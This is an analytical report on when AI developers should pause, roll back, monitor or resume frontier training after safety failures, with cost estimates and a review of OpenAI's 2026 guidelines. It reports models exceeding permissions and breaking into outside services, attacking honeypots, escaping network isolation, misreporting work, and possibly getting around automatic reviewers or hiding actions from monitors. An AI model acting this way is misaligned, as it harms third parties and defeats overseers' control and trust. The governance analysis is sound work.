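Suppose a training run costs 100 units and the product is worth 150 if released. At the start, training is worthwhile only if the chance of release is at least 67% (100/150). When the run is 80% complete, only 20 units of cost remain, so a chance of just over 13% is enough (20/150). A developer will therefore continue training a model whose chance of release would have been too low to justify starting. Once the run is over, stopping saves nothing, and each refusal to release the model costs the developer the product's full value.

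This calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders, which the developer may not have to pay for. In his post on GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI treats RL as something that must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. Heelan argues that the company should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. Such a guarantee is probably impossible, but he is right to put the burden on the developer, because its own calculation is a poor guide to whether it should continue when the danger falls on others.

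Announcing a release early adds to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August, while OpenAI was still assessing Astra, that the company would eventually release it. The safeguards may well have been good enough by September, but promising a product makes it more awkward for a company to withhold it. A company can still do so, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, at least when the model would also have been a poor product.

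### Limiting a release

A developer can also limit who gets a model, or release it to many people and restrict what they can do with it.

OpenAI restricted both who could use Astra and which abilities they got. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave access only to businesses, so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their systems. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the strongest cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access later to more security teams through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. The published cyber results come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, which is less restricted than the one ordinary customers get.

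For everyone else, OpenAI relied partly on refusals. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate safety systems can catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk face stricter refusals. The company warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

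Anthropic had earlier made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations, and Semafor compares Astra's launch to that release. Anthropic thus used two remedies on Mythos Preview: the February rollback for its behaviour and restricted access for its dangerous abilities.

If a developer limits a release to chosen organisations, those organisations still get the model's full abilities, so safety depends on whether they behave well and keep their access secure. Limiting the model's abilities instead allows more people to benefit, but the restrictions have to hold against everyone who tries to break them.

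Both kinds of limit suit capability failures better than behaviour failures. A trusted security team can make good use of a dangerous cyber ability, but it gains nothing from a model that lies about its work, and it may trust that model too much. This may be why OpenAI released Astra under restrictions but refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Monitoring can help when a model exceeds its permissions, and OpenAI added such monitoring to Astra, but monitoring is less useful against a false report that looks like an ordinary one.

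### What has to be in place

After a safeguard failure, a developer should not keep training while release is blocked, because training also depends on the broken safeguard. It has to repair the sandbox or the monitoring first, at least for any run that uses tools. After a capability or behaviour failure, continuing to train can be defensible under four conditions.

The developer has to secure the weights to the level needed for the model it expects at the end of the run. Security that is adequate for today's checkpoint may be inadequate a month later, and upgrading it then could mean stopping the run anyway. Good security keeps thieves from getting the model and ordinary employees from taking or using it without permission.

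The developer also has to limit internal use of the model based on how it failed. A model that failed because it misreports its work should not write safety tests, grade the training of other models or review security code, even if it is the best tool available. A model that exceeds its permissions should be given few of them. These limits reduce the damage from a failure and keep the fault from spreading to later models. OpenAI's September guidelines do not cover internal use, as The Indian Express points out, so a developer needs separate rules for what its staff do with the model.

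The third condition is monitoring that covers training, evaluations and internal use, with people or software able to stop the model. In November, OpenAI said its protections for internal use focus on attempts to bypass security restrictions and on leaks of sensitive information, according to IT之家. Monitoring uses extra computation, but without it the developer would be training a model with a known fault and would notice the next failure only by chance.

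Finally, there has to be a later gate where people can refuse release even after the company has spent the money, using criteria it set before the result was known. OpenAI's guidelines call for approval by senior leaders, and thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to block a model is not limited to one level of management. This is sensible because three senior executives may all be under the same pressure to launch.

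The developer should also set a gate before the later one, at the next scheduled test. If the rate of bad behaviour has not fallen by then, the plan isn't working, and the developer should pause training or roll back. Without such a limit, the developer could justify any amount of further training by saying that later training will fix the problem.

### What outsiders can learn about internal models

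Outsiders usually cannot tell whether these conditions hold. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, one developer said outside testers had finished all their tests for scheming, cyber attacks and a model's awareness of its own situation before broad internal deployment. Another said outside safety tests had finished only afterwards. Tests that finish this late can still inform a release decision, but they can't protect the company or anyone else during the first weeks of internal use.

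State laws require some reporting on internal use, but the summaries that developers send to California are not public. Voluntary disclosure can be slow. Transformer calculates that OpenAI reported the long-horizon model's public submission at least 10 weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company celebrated the same model's mathematical result without mentioning the problem.

Access for outsiders began to improve in November 2026. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with its internal models and records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

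Two of the assessments described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* bear directly on models that a company trains but has not released. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether it would be visible in their reasoning. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, using checkpoints and records from the run. It can search for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, which a company's published results cannot show.

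Publication is more limited. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

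In September, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but the agreements fall well short of this. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

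According to thezvi, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor might therefore find that a checkpoint deceives its users without learning whether staff had agreed to stop using it. This criticism matters most for a company that is still training a model it has refused to release.

Court cases may make more information public. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case goes far enough, the state could seek internal records that the assessors have no right to publish.

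## What each option costs on one example run

Developers have published few figures on what a failed gate costs them, so this section compares the options in dollars on the invented run below. The cheapest repair uses about 1% of the run's computing budget, and the most expensive uses at least half. Most of the options also delay the finished model, and each leaves a different risk.

### The example run

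The example makes four assumptions:

- The developer trains on 100,000 accelerators, the chips that do the calculations.
- Each accelerator costs $2.50 an hour.
- The run should last 90 days, including pretraining and the later stages.
- A checkpoint fails a safety gate on day 45, and most of the remaining training is RL.

The daily cost in dollars is

$$100{,}000 \times 24 \times 2.50 = 6{,}000{,}000.$$

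The whole run therefore costs $540 million, and the developer has spent half of that when the checkpoint fails.

At 2026 prices, $2.50 an hour matches the price of older chips. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from Silicon Data, puts Nvidia's H100 at $2 to $3 an hour in August and the newer B200 at $5.50 to $5.80. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives a median of $5.45 for the newest group of chips in November. Some on-demand prices are higher. The cloud company Nebius raised its rates on October 1 to $4.50 for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

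At $5.45 an hour, the example cluster would cost about $13 million a day and the run about $1.2 billion. The computing costs below would roughly double. But newer chips do more work per hour, so the developer would need fewer for the same training. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the rental price still measures what it gives up when they stand idle.

The cluster size is harder to check directly, but the run's total computation can be roughly compared with published estimates. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large job might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates 3.5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025, so the example is a plausible size for a frontier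 run of that time. Runs in late 2026 may be larger, but Epoch AI lists the computation behind later models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 as unknown.

### Pausing for a fortnight

A 14-day pause costs $84 million in computing if the whole cluster stands idle, or about $25 million if the developer moves 70% of the chips to other useful work.

The lower figure assumes the other work is worth as much as the training it replaces. It may be worth less, since the developer had chosen to use the chips for training. If it is worth half as much, the pause costs about $55 million.

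Work for paying customers could be worth more. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI adds a 70% margin to its computing costs. At that margin, computing that costs $2.50 sells for about $8.30. A developer with more customers than it can serve might earn extra revenue during a pause, but it would still finish the new model late.

The cost rises in proportion to the length of the pause, so an 11-day halt like OpenAI's in September would tie up $66 million on this cluster. A 30-minute stop to check an alert costs $125,000, so even 100 false alarms of that length would use only about 2% of the budget.

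None of these figures includes the repair itself, which may take longer than the planned fortnight.

### Rolling back ten days

If the developer returns to a checkpoint from day 35, it has to repeat ten days of training, which costs $60 million. At the same daily rate, the three days that Anthropic discarded in February would cost $18 million.

Finding the cause adds to the cost. Suppose the behaviour appeared within a half-day stretch of training, and the developer repeats that stretch twice with a suspect dataset and twice without it. Each repeat costs $3 million on the full cluster, so all four cost $12 million and take two days.

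Going back further than seems necessary costs $6 million for each extra day. Suppose the developer is choosing between checkpoints from day 35 and day 33. If the day-35 checkpoint already contains the fault and the developer finds out only on reaching day 45 again, a second rollback, to day 33, costs another $72 million. Starting from day 33 costs $12 million more than starting from day 35, so it is the better choice if it lowers the chance of a second rollback by more than about 17 percentage points (12/72). Starting earlier is worth less if the fault would show up sooner in the rerun.

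### Changing the training

Fine-tuning is the cheapest repair. An attempt that uses 1,000 chips for two days costs $120,000. Fifty such attempts cost $6 million, the same as running the full cluster for one day. Leaving the cluster idle for a week while the team looks for a repair would cost $42 million, seven times as much as the 50 attempts.

Tests add little to the cost of the run. If each trial uses eight chips for an hour, a test with 800 trials costs $16,000. The six-test search through 64 checkpoints from the earlier example would cost $96,000, and testing every checkpoint would cost about $1 million. A developer therefore has little financial reason to skip a repeat test, though designing good tests also takes skilled staff.

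The cost of changing the RL is proportional to RL's share of the run. If the developer corrects its graders and repeats RL that uses 10% of the planned compute, it spends $54 million and finishes nine days later.

New pretraining data can cost far more. To filter out specialised knowledge, the developer has to restart from day one and repeat $270 million of training. If the checkpoint had failed on day 80, the restart would have cost $480 million, or 89% of the run. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, the filter itself used less than 1% of the training computation, which would cost at most about $5 million here.

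### Carrying on with monitoring

Monitoring costs depend on how much of the training is inference, which means running the model to produce output. In RL, the model does this every time it attempts a task. Suppose inference takes up 60% of the remaining $270 million, and monitoring adds 20% to the inference it covers, as at OpenAI. The extra cost in millions of dollars is

$$270 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 32.4.$$

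If the developer can't add chips, the run finishes about five days late instead. OpenAI cautions that its overhead varies substantially between workloads. The cost would be about $16 million if inference made up 30% of the computing, and about $43 million if it made up 80%. Pretraining on stored text involves little inference, so monitoring should add almost nothing there.

Continuing costs $32 million if the finished model passes. If there is a one-in-three chance that it still fails, the developer should add a third of the remaining $270 million, for an expected cost of about $122 million. A two-week pause with the whole cluster idle costs less than that, so pausing may save money if it shows whether the developer can fix the model.

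A developer will often combine the options. Suppose it pauses for five days to find the cause, rolls back ten days, and then monitors the remaining 55 days of training. The pause costs $30 million, the repeated training $60 million and the monitoring about $40 million. Together they cost $130 million, or 24% of the original budget, and the model arrives about three weeks late.

### The cost of finishing late

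If the finished model would earn more than $6 million a day in profit, each day of sales lost to delay costs more than a day of the idle cluster. This assumes that rivals' models and the developer's own next model still arrive on schedule, so the delayed model has less time on the market.

One way to measure the lost progress is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is 0.27 points a week, or about half a point in two weeks. By comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by about eight points. Half a point is too small to measure reliably, because the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol alone is almost six points wide.

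A two-week delay matters more in the competition for first place. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. If a rival's next release date doesn't change, a model that arrives two weeks late loses 29% of a seven-week lead. Margins can also be narrow. In June, Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by less than 0.8 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

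Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It expects several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A developer could therefore lose first place because of a short pause, even if its customers barely notice a difference in quality.

Longer delays are harder to dismiss. Restarting the example run delays it by 45 days, which is equivalent to about 1.7 points on the index and nearly all of a median lead. These estimates also depend on progress remaining steady. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, each week of delay will set the developer back further.

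A pause may not delay the next product, so outsiders can't measure its effect from the next release date. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman still expected to ship new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

### Whether a lone pause helps less careful rivals

When Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, it argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals could benefit. The strength of that argument depends on how far the developer would fall behind and which rival would gain.

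A two-week pause is unlikely to put a Chinese developer in the lead. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. More recently, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level GPT-5.4 Pro had passed a little over four months earlier. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about four months since January 2026. Another American company is most likely to benefit from a short pause, and it may be at least as careful as the one that paused.

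The argument is stronger against repeated pauses. Four two-week pauses in a year add up to eight weeks, which is longer than the median lead. A developer that keeps finding the same fault could fall well behind, so it has a competitive reason to fix the cause the first time.

Rivals may also be pausing at about the same time. In August 2026, OpenAI appeared to be the only developer slowing down. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had just published a risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed a partial pause. When developers keep their pauses private, each can overestimate how far it would fall behind by pausing.

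If the leading developers all paused for the same fortnight, none would lose ground to the others. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants work to begin on ways for companies and governments to agree on such slowdowns, which suggests that adequate ones don't exist yet. For now, a developer has to decide without knowing what its rivals will do. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, whom The Next Web also cites, thought that OpenAI's effort looked genuine but that its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure.

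Fear of less careful rivals is a weak reason to refuse one short pause after a serious failure, but a better reason to want coordination before a long pause.

### Unwarranted halts and missed failures

A developer can err by halting a safe run or by continuing a dangerous one. It can compare the two errors by their expected cost, which is the size of each loss multiplied by its probability.

Let $p$ be the chance of serious harm if the developer carries on, and $r$ the share of that risk that the pause and repair remove. Let $q$ be the added chance that a less careful rival causes similar harm because of the pause. If $H$ is the cost of the harm and $C$ the cost of the pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

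$$(rp - q)H > C.$$

The table shows how large $p$ has to be if the repair removes all the risk and the pause doesn't make rivals more dangerous. The right-hand column adds lost profit of $6 million a day to the cost of a fully idle cluster.

| Cost of the harm | Pause costs $25 million | Pause costs $84 million | Pause costs $168 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| $10 billion | 0.25% | 0.84% | 1.7% |
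| $100 billion | 0.025% | 0.084% | 0.17% |

An $84 million pause is worthwhile if it prevents a risk of more than about one in 1,200 of $100 billion in harm, which is close to the scale that OpenAI's framework defines as severe. If the harm would be only $50 million, the pause would cost more than the harm even if the harm were certain, so the developer should look for a cheaper response, such as withdrawing the faulty environments.

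The formula also applies to the argument about rivals. If there is a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm, and an $84 million pause would halve that chance, the pause is still worthwhile unless it raises the risk from rivals by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A two-week pause seems unlikely to raise it that much, but a delay of many months might.

At these stakes, a developer can accept many unnecessary pauses. Suppose it pauses ten times and only one of the failures is real, with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The ten pauses cost $840 million and prevent $1 billion in expected harm.

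Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile. Halting the run for six hours to repeat a test costs $1.5 million. If half of all failed tests are false alarms and a repeat test identifies them, repeating saves an average of $42 million in unnecessary pauses.

In the earlier example with 20 tests, requiring a second failure cut the chance of a false alarm from 64% to 5%, but it also cut the chance of catching a real problem from 90% to 81%. For a safe checkpoint, repeating failed tests saves about $50 million in expected pause costs. For a faulty checkpoint with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, it adds $90 million in expected harm. Repeating is worthwhile if fewer than about 36% of checkpoints are faulty. If a faulty checkpoint has a 10% chance of causing that harm, this threshold drops to about 5%, and the developer should usually act on the first failure.

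The developer may also bear only part of the harm. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, pausing makes financial sense for it only when the risk is ten times as high as in the table. Rules that make developers pay for more of the harm would narrow this gap.

Nobody can measure a one-in-1,200 chance of catastrophe with much confidence, and a dollar figure is a crude way to count deaths. Exact estimates matter less when the possible harm is very large, because even a small reduction in risk then justifies a two-week pause. The developer still needs good reason to think the pause will lead to a repair, because if $r$ is zero, the pause has no benefit however large the possible harm.

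### What the public figures leave out

OpenAI's 20% monitoring figure does not refer to a fifth of the company's total computing. On the example run, monitoring at that rate adds 12% to the cost of the remaining training and 6% to the cost of the whole run. OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, as The Next Web points out, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into dollars. The company has said it won't pass the cost on to customers.

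OpenAI also wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it did not give a total. The phrase could refer to anything from engineers' time to idle chips and late products.

The best dollar figure is an outside estimate for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack. OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference in early August that the investigation had used 3 million chip-hours, with AI agents searching more than 7 billion logs. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and she considered $7 million a safe guess. That is about $2.33 per chip-hour, close to the price in the example. The example's whole cluster could do the same work in 30 hours for $7.5 million.

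This estimate may not be extra spending, because OpenAI could have taken the chips from its existing research budget, as Forlini notes. It covers only the work up to early August, when the investigation was still under way, and leaves out staff time, the delay to research, and the losses of Hugging Face and the other services that the agents broke into. The total cost was therefore probably much higher than $7 million, but no public figure exists for it.

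### The options compared

The table uses the assumptions above. The costs cover computing only, so repairs to safeguards, staff time and lost sales would come on top.

| Option | Failures it suits | Computing cost | Delay | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for 14 days | Safeguard failure, or any failure with an unknown cause | $25 million to $84 million | 14 days | The model hasn't changed, and staff or thieves could still use it |
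| Roll back ten days | Recent behaviour failure with a known cause | $60 million, plus about $12 million to find the cause | 10 to 12 days | The fault may be older than the checkpoint, or may return |
| Fine-tune on better examples | Behaviour failure late in training | About $6 million for 50 attempts | Days to weeks | The model may learn only to pass the test |
| Repeat some RL with corrected graders | Behaviour failure that came from RL | $54 million for 10% of the run | 9 days | Other faulty tasks may teach the behaviour again |
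| Restart with filtered pretraining data | Capability failure that depends on specialised knowledge | $270 million on day 45, $480 million on day 80 | 45 to 80 days | The model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it |
| Continue with monitoring and block release | Capability failure with strong security, or behaviour failure that later training may fix | $32 million, plus $270 million if the finished model fails | About 5 days | Harm during training or internal use, or theft of a more capable model |

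## Deciding when training may resume

A developer can reasonably stop a run on suspicion, because a short pause does little harm compared with a severe accident. Before restarting, it needs positive evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI restarted frontier training in August and October 2026 and published some of its evidence, along with guidelines on what a developer should have to show. But it did not publish measurable conditions beforehand, so outsiders can't tell what evidence it would have considered insufficient.

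### Why the bar for restarting should be higher

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a "danger threshold" for pausing training and a separate "safety threshold" for resuming it. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would stop training it and hold back similar models, and other developers would do the same once they heard of the failure. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold higher, so that a model has to pass a more demanding and more varied set of tests than the one it failed.

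They don't argue for the gap at length, but simple probability supports it. Suppose a test catches a fault 80% of the time and never fails a sound model. If 5% of checkpoints have the fault, one that passes still has about a 1% chance of having it:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95} \approx 0.01.$$

Now suppose a checkpoint has failed, and the developer's repair had an even chance of working. If the repaired checkpoint passes the same test, there is about a 17% chance that it still has the fault:

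$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 0.17.$$

The same pass is therefore much less reassuring after a failure. The developer would need the model to pass three independent tests to get the chance below 1%. Running one test three times would not be enough, because a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again.

A gap between the limits for stopping and resuming also keeps a run from stopping and starting by chance. If both limits are 1% and the model's true rate of bad behaviour is close to 1%, the model will pass some tests and fail others without changing.

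The drawback is that a developer that must pass a harder test after failing one has a reason to test less often, or to set the danger threshold too high for its models to reach. Requiring a harder test before restarting works best if the team running the training doesn't choose when to test.

The requirements for resuming training depend on the type of failure. After a behaviour failure, the developer can require a lower rate of bad behaviour than the one that triggered the pause. After a capability failure, the model can usually still do the dangerous thing, so the requirements have to apply to the safeguards around it. Alaga and Schuett, who wrote mainly about dangerous capabilities, left open what safeguards would be adequate. They called for more research on this and expected the decision-maker to need discretion.

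### OpenAI's guidelines for continuing a run

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on the safety documentation a developer should complete before starting or continuing any frontier RL run. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

For alignment training, the developer explains how it has reduced the chance of teaching bad behaviour. It reviews datasets with software and by hand, uses agents to find and repair faulty RL environments, and adjusts its graders. The Indian Express adds that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. For containment, the developer repeatedly attacks its own sandboxes, the infrastructure around them, and any service the model could reach during training. For monitoring, it must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour and set a time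 limit for responding to priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

This last rule protects against an alert that nobody sees, but not against one that someone sees and leaves unresolved, as happened in the September breach. OpenAI's August rule covers that case better because it makes a pause the default for an unexplained alert.

Once the documentation is ready, another team member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and making a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

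Separate vetoes help most if the reviewers judge independently. If each reviewer would block an unsafe restart half the time, at least one of three independent reviewers would block it 87.5% of the time ($1 - 0.5^3$). If all three read the same summary and face the same launch date, the figure could be close to 50%. It is also unclear how a veto fits with the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive.

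A written dissent is useful only if staff feel free to write a harsh one. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expects the dismissals to discourage people from speaking. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The researchers believe those reasons were a pretext for dismissing them over their safety advocacy. Outsiders can't tell which side is right, but the dispute may still affect what the next dissenter is willing to write.

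According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but also to play down an incident. The guidelines counter that temptation by letting employees request the original transcripts and requiring the developer to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

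Approval can also lapse if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The developer then has to start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. Such problems can come from outside the company. While testing its defences before the October restart, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February but no new version had come out, so a safety case that relied on the released version would have been wrong from the start.

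Engineers in other industries also keep safety cases up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. OpenAI's guidelines apply before deployment, but only to RL training. Feakins and colleagues warn that writing a separate safety case for each stage can miss how one stage affects another. For example, a fault from pretraining might appear only once RL has made the model more capable.

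### How far the guidelines had come by December

OpenAI had already begun to implement the guidelines when it published them, as both Chinese reports note. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wrote that following them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was, though he did not know whether that would be enough. On November 18, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, among other processes, and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By then, some critical alerts also paused work automatically.

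It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was following the rest. As of early December, it did not appear to have published a completed safety case, a written dissent, a record of any veto, or the framework meant to codify the guidelines. The October 1 restart, three days after the guidelines, was an early chance to apply them. OpenAI's public explanation of the restart focused on security tests and repairs, and it is unclear whether anyone wrote a safety case for it.

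### The evidence for the August restart

OpenAI described its conditions for the August restart only in general terms. On August 18, it wrote that its largest run would wait while it used smaller runs to assess model behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security). It did not say how much evidence would be enough. In its September 1 post on the restart, OpenAI named areas it had worked on, such as isolation, network controls and monitoring, but not the standard each had to meet.

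The same post included test results for Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. In the test built from the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted decoy systems, or honeypots, 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test in a simulated environment where safeguards could observe the models but not intervene, so they could not have produced Astra's result by blocking it. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it hadn't given up on all of them.

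Another test started just after an automatic reviewer had rejected an action the model had proposed. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weakness in the reviewer's configuration. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

The gap between Sol and Astra on the honeypot test is very unlikely to be luck. A model that attacked the decoys 56% of the time would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of leaving them alone in ten independent tests. The result is good evidence that Astra was much less likely than Sol to repeat the July attack under similar conditions. But OpenAI reported the percentages without the number of tests, so Astra's 0% rate doesn't show how rare such attempts are.

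The test is also weak evidence about other kinds of misconduct, because OpenAI built it from an incident it already understood. The company was strengthening its alignment training in response to the same incident, so if Astra trained on similar tasks, it may have learned to behave well in this situation without learning to respect limits in general. It may also have recognised the test. OpenAI's belief that its production safeguards would have prevented the July attack has a similar weakness, because it also rests on tests against a known event.

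Later failures show that one model's good score is a poor guide to the next model's behaviour. In September, a different model got past its network isolation, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope. These failures do not refute Astra's result, but the largest run was apparently meant for future versions of Astra. The honeypot test therefore supports releasing Astra better than it supports restarting that run.

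A stronger test would withhold some incidents from the people making the repair. OpenAI has notified many organisations, so it has many cases to use. It could give half of them to the repair team and have a separate team build tests from the rest. If the repaired model improved about as much on the withheld incidents as on the ones the repair team saw, the repair would be more likely to work in new situations too.

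### Whether the exit conditions are circular

One criticism of published exit conditions is that they are circular. OpenAI can end a halt at the Critical level by specifying safeguards that meet a standard its framework doesn't define. On September 1, it said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which repeats the framework's own wording. Readers can't tell from this what would have led OpenAI to judge the safeguards insufficient.

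The criticism is mostly right, although OpenAI does have to specify the safeguards, and it published test results. The bigger problem is that if a developer writes its standard after learning what its safeguards can do, it can choose one they already meet. A standard can be defined earlier. For protecting weights from theft, the research organisation RAND has published five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. Alignment and monitoring seem to have no comparable scale.

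One reply is that a developer can't set the standard for resuming training until it understands the failure. A leaking sandbox and a model that lies about its work require different evidence, and a rule written in advance may fit neither. Alaga and Schuett expect each restart to need its own judgement, based on technical, social and organisational factors. Feakins and colleagues likewise object to turning safety cases into hard standards, because safety cases come from a kind of regulation that sets goals and lets engineers argue that they have met them.

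This is a good reason not to fix every detail before a pause, but the developer can still set criteria after diagnosing the failure and before testing the repair. It could also publish in advance the decisions that don't depend on the failure, such as who signs, what level of statistical confidence the tests need, and whether a separate team runs them. If nobody has written down what would count as failure, a safety case can more easily become the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn of, a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps an argument.

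Another reply is that outside reviewers can judge whether safeguards are adequate without a fixed standard. Westover (2026) doubts this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies could carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". He would prefer simpler limits for now, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

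Such a limit is easier to check than a safety case, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a repair to a failed checkpoint worked. Westover's objection is also weaker when the question is narrow. An outside reviewer can test whether a model still misreports its work without deciding whether the model is safe in every way.

Reviewers also need the power to act on their findings. In the version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that they find particularly promising, several developers use the same auditor and agree to resume training only with its permission. This would make the thresholds consistent across companies. But developers may be unwilling to give one organisation so much power when a pause could cost them millions or even billions of dollars in revenue.

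Agreements between developers also carry legal risk. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, calls Alaga and Schuett's scheme the most developed pause proposal. It notes that a court would treat a coordinated pause as automatically illegal under antitrust law if it considered the pause an agreement to restrict output. The risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. Common criteria might instead come from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form this body by early 2027, according to thezvi's post on GPT-6.1 Astra.

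### What METR and Redwood Research verified

METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI shows how much outsiders can check and how much they may have to leave unresolved. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from each organisation examined the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them.

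Besides the flaw that could have let agents hide their actions, METR found a possible way for agents to exceed their restrictions. It also estimated that the monitoring system could cover about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If a monitor with that coverage catches 95% of the misconduct it can see, and misconduct is equally common in the traffic it can't see, it catches between 71% and 89% overall. It would catch less if agents could choose to act where they weren't monitored. A clean monitoring record from that period is therefore limited evidence that the models behaved well.

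METR and Redwood did not test OpenAI's patches. They assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, although OpenAI was expanding it during their visit. In November, OpenAI wrote that it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. If so, much of the gap in coverage may have closed, but no outside organisation appears to have confirmed this publicly.

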